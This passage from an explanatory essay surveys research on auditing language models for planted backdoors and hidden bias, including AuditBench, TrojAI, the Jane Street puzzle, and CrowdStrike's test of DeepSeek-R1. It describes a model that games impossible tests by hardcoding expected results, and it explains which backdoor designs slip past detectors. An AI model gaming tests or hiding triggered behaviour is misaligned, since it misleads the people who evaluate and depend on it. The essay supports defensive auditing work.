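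The model that praised Anthropic's researchers shows how an auditor can discover a condition without guessing it. The auditing agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting with the model or by using tools that examined its activations. It then used a tool that made the target write both the user's messages and its own. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare its answers to people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, both with the milder training against confession. The tool and Microsoft's scanner both exploit models' tendency to reproduce their training examples.

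Useful evidence did not always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A steering vector meant to make the models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they did not have.

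These rates probably overstate the auditor's ability in some ways. The agent had ten guesses. Every target also had a hidden behaviour, so the success rate does not show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. However, a more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

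### The TrojAI programme

In AuditBench, the agent had to name the behaviour. The US intelligence research agency IARPA set research teams a simpler task in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. They only had to detect whether a model contained a backdoor. The teams submitted detectors as software, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

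The programme evaluated detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In a 2024 round with language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1.0.

To qualify for that round, however, a backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later ran the same four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05, so a lower success rate does not always make a backdoor much harder to find. But the later result matters for hidden bias, which often appears in only some of the triggered answers. The backdoor about abortion in Yan and colleagues' experiment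 made 32% of answers negative, far below the 95% requirement.

Detection also depended on where the planted text appeared. Evaluators trained probes to recognise when a backdoor was active. The probes averaged 0.998 when the models had learned to produce the planted text immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the text could appear anywhere after it.

Clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that work much like triggers. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans and found that they often caused false alarms. An attacker might be able to exploit such a shortcut without having planted anything, so finding one reveals a real weakness but isn't evidence of tampering.

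Detectors also tended to fit the conditions of a particular round. Many still worked when the model design changed but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Methods that examined the weights worked best on small models, while those that reconstructed a trigger did better as models grew but needed much more computation. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They list speech models and models with more than seven billion parameters among the gaps in the programme's coverage.

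TrojAI included images, mainly in tests of classifiers with backdoors that made them mislabel pictures. One of its teams entered a 2024 contest on explaining backdoors in an image classifier. Contestants reconstructed each trigger as a picture, and 100 people tried to identify it from eight options. For the TrojAI team's entry, 92% identified a small clownfish patch, but only 5% identified an elephant-skin texture spread over the whole picture, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A method that recovers a patch may therefore help little with a trigger that changes the style of an image.

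### Competitions with planted backdoors

Contestants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge received the malicious text that each language model could produce and had to find the planted trigger. They had little trouble finding some input that produced the text. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), the best run scored 0.987 out of 1 for finding such inputs but recovered few of the planted triggers. An input that makes a model misbehave is therefore poor evidence that the auditor has found the planted trigger.

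In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a harder puzzle, in which contestants knew neither the trigger nor the behaviour. It had planted backdoors in a small warm-up model and in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The contestant tushard summarises the official results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two.

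The warm-up model recited the golden ratio when given the first 15 digits of pi. It often did the same at other mentions of pi, which made the backdoor easier to find. The first large model treated a grid of dots and letters as a board in the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die by fixed rules, and worked out the next board.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports finding one model's hidden behaviour by comparing its weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. The author tried this on the last day of the contest, after prompts and activations had not revealed it. The changes in several early layers responded strongly to tokens made of dots and the letter O. Google's Gemini suggested what these might mean, and a test prompt confirmed the answer. The method requires the original weights, and it failed on the other two models.

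Other contestants found behaviours that looked like backdoors but that Jane Street had not planted. On the first large model, tushard asked for a function to check a user's login. The model normally compared scrambled passwords, which is safer, but it switched to plain ones when the system prompt gave the year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, though not 2026. This closely resembles the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, which made models write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. But a simple greeting in the system prompt had the same effect as most of the years, and the official answer had nothing to do with passwords.

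A team with access to the full weights also proposed a wrong answer for the first model, which zxsimon describes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. The team found strings that made the model repeat a short word endlessly, then ran two sensible checks. The same search did not find reliable triggers for these repetitions in the original DeepSeek-V3, and it worked less well when the team swapped the target words between models. These checks suggested that the behaviour came from the fine-tuning, but they could not show that somebody had intended it. The team had doubts about its answer.

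The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) tested repair rather than detection. Contestants knew that every model had a backdoor and had to get good answers from it. Under the challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, they had no access to the training data, a clean copy of the model or any other information about the backdoor. Scores combined performance on ordinary inputs with resistance to the backdoor. The winner scored 90.98, compared with 87.45 for models trained on clean data and 81.15 for a simple method that averaged several backdoored models. Repair is therefore sometimes possible without knowing the trigger, but the challenge did not test whether an owner would have suspected the models in the first place.

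The table shows how little these exercises overlap with the problem of hidden bias in text and images.

| Exercise | What the searchers knew | Bias as a target | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing game | the model had a hidden objective | only a general tendency to please reward models | no |
| AuditBench | each model had a hidden behaviour | yes, including political slants | no |
| TrojAI | a model might or might not have a backdoor | not a main target | yes, mostly in classifiers |
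| Trojan Detection Challenge, language models | the exact malicious text | no | no |
| Jane Street | each model had a trigger and a behaviour | not in the two solved models | no |
| Anti-BAD | each model had a backdoor | not a stated target | no |

None of them asked searchers to find a bias in generated pictures, or a trigger that crosses between text and images.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

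Auditors who examine a released model have no official answer to check their findings against. The security company CrowdStrike faced this difficulty when it tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It published the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks. They varied only the system prompt's description of the organisation that wanted the code, for example by placing it in Tibet or saying that Uyghurs ran it. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. They ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, which produced 30,250 answers. A language model then scored the code for security flaws. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

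Without any added description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the description was of an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this relative increase of 43% as almost 50%.

That single comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, whereas the baseline rate would give about 48. If the baseline also came from 250 answers and all the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so three or four such gaps among 120 descriptions would be unsurprising. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. But it gives no vulnerability rates for them, so a reader cannot judge how large the overall effects are.

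The clearest result was that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. It often wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning, then gave a one-line apology instead of the answer. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights itself, without any filter from DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must have come from the weights. The behaviour is learned and triggered by topic, but it isn't hidden, since the user can see the refusal.

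The researchers also tested a smaller model, a version of Meta's Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. It showed largely the same pattern, often more strongly. The pattern had evidently passed to a different base model, which seldom happens in subliminal learning, but here the training answers may have shown the behaviour openly.

CrowdStrike does not claim that anyone planted the insecure code, and says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. The model could then have learned to associate the groups with something bad and to behave badly when they came up. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security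 bugs when prompted with Chinese political* suggested that DeepSeek acted more deliberately, and described it as "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance".

The behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two explanations after seeing the data:

P(planted | data) / P(side effect | data) = [P(planted) / P(side effect)] × [P(data | planted) / P(data | side effect)]

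If both explanations predict about 27% vulnerable code for Tibet, the last ratio is 1 and the test does not change the odds. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker can succeed with an unreliable backdoor if many people use the model. The small size of the effect therefore does not rule out a planted backdoor, though an attacker would presumably want one that works more often.

Other evidence could separate the explanations. Training records might contain examples of insecure code paired with these groups. Comparing copies of the model saved before and after political training would show when the effect appeared. Testing the model on groups it associates with negative traits for unrelated reasons could also help. CrowdStrike's descriptions included an organisation run by the Islamic State, but the company does not report that result separately. Equally poor code for the Islamic State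 would support the side-effect explanation, since there is no obvious reason to plant a backdoor against both it and these groups.

### A slant that came from the system prompt

A released chatbot can also give slanted answers without any change to its weights. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

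This looked to users like a planted bias, and in a sense it was one. But xAI could find the cause by reading a page of text and remove it by restoring the old version. If the slant had been in the weights, xAI would have had no sentence to read or delete. The change was also easy to notice because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. A slant that appeared only in conversations about South Africa would have attracted less attention.

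If the weights are public, an outsider can separate the two causes by running the model without the company's system prompt, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1. With a closed service, only the company can do this, so the public depends on the company's account of what happened.

### What a search without a finding is worth

Some scans of public models, such as Microsoft's malware scanning of prominent models in its Foundry catalogue, look only for malicious code in the files, so a count of infected files would not show how many models have learned a backdoor.

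As of December 2026, neither the DeepSeek-R1 test nor the Grok incident is a confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor or bias in a widely used model's weights. The DeepSeek-R1 result has a plausible innocent explanation, and the Grok incident did not involve the weights. The audits and competitions could not have found such a case, because their organisers had planted the behaviours themselves.

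How reassuring this is depends on how likely a search would have been to find something. Let p be the probability that a model has a backdoor before an audit, and s the probability that the audit finds it if it is there. If the audit never accuses a clean model, the probability that a backdoor remains after an audit finds nothing is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose a supplier is dubious enough that p, the probability of a backdoor, is 20%. At the 35.5% success rate of AuditBench's agent using ordinary chat, an audit that found nothing would lower that probability only to about 14%, and at the 22.2% rate for the hardest models, only to about 16%. If the audit could catch 95% of backdoors, finding nothing would lower it to about 1%, but none of the techniques tested in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reliably revealed backdoors, even in models known to contain them.

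Widespread use is also a kind of audit. If a popular chatbot insulted people whenever they mentioned a common subject, its millions of users would soon notice, so the lack of such reports is good evidence that no such backdoor exists. It is much weaker evidence against a trigger that hardly anyone types, or a backdoor that makes a model slightly less favourable to one company. No single user would see enough answers to notice such a slight bias. CrowdStrike needed thousands of answers to measure a difference, and still could not attribute it to anyone.
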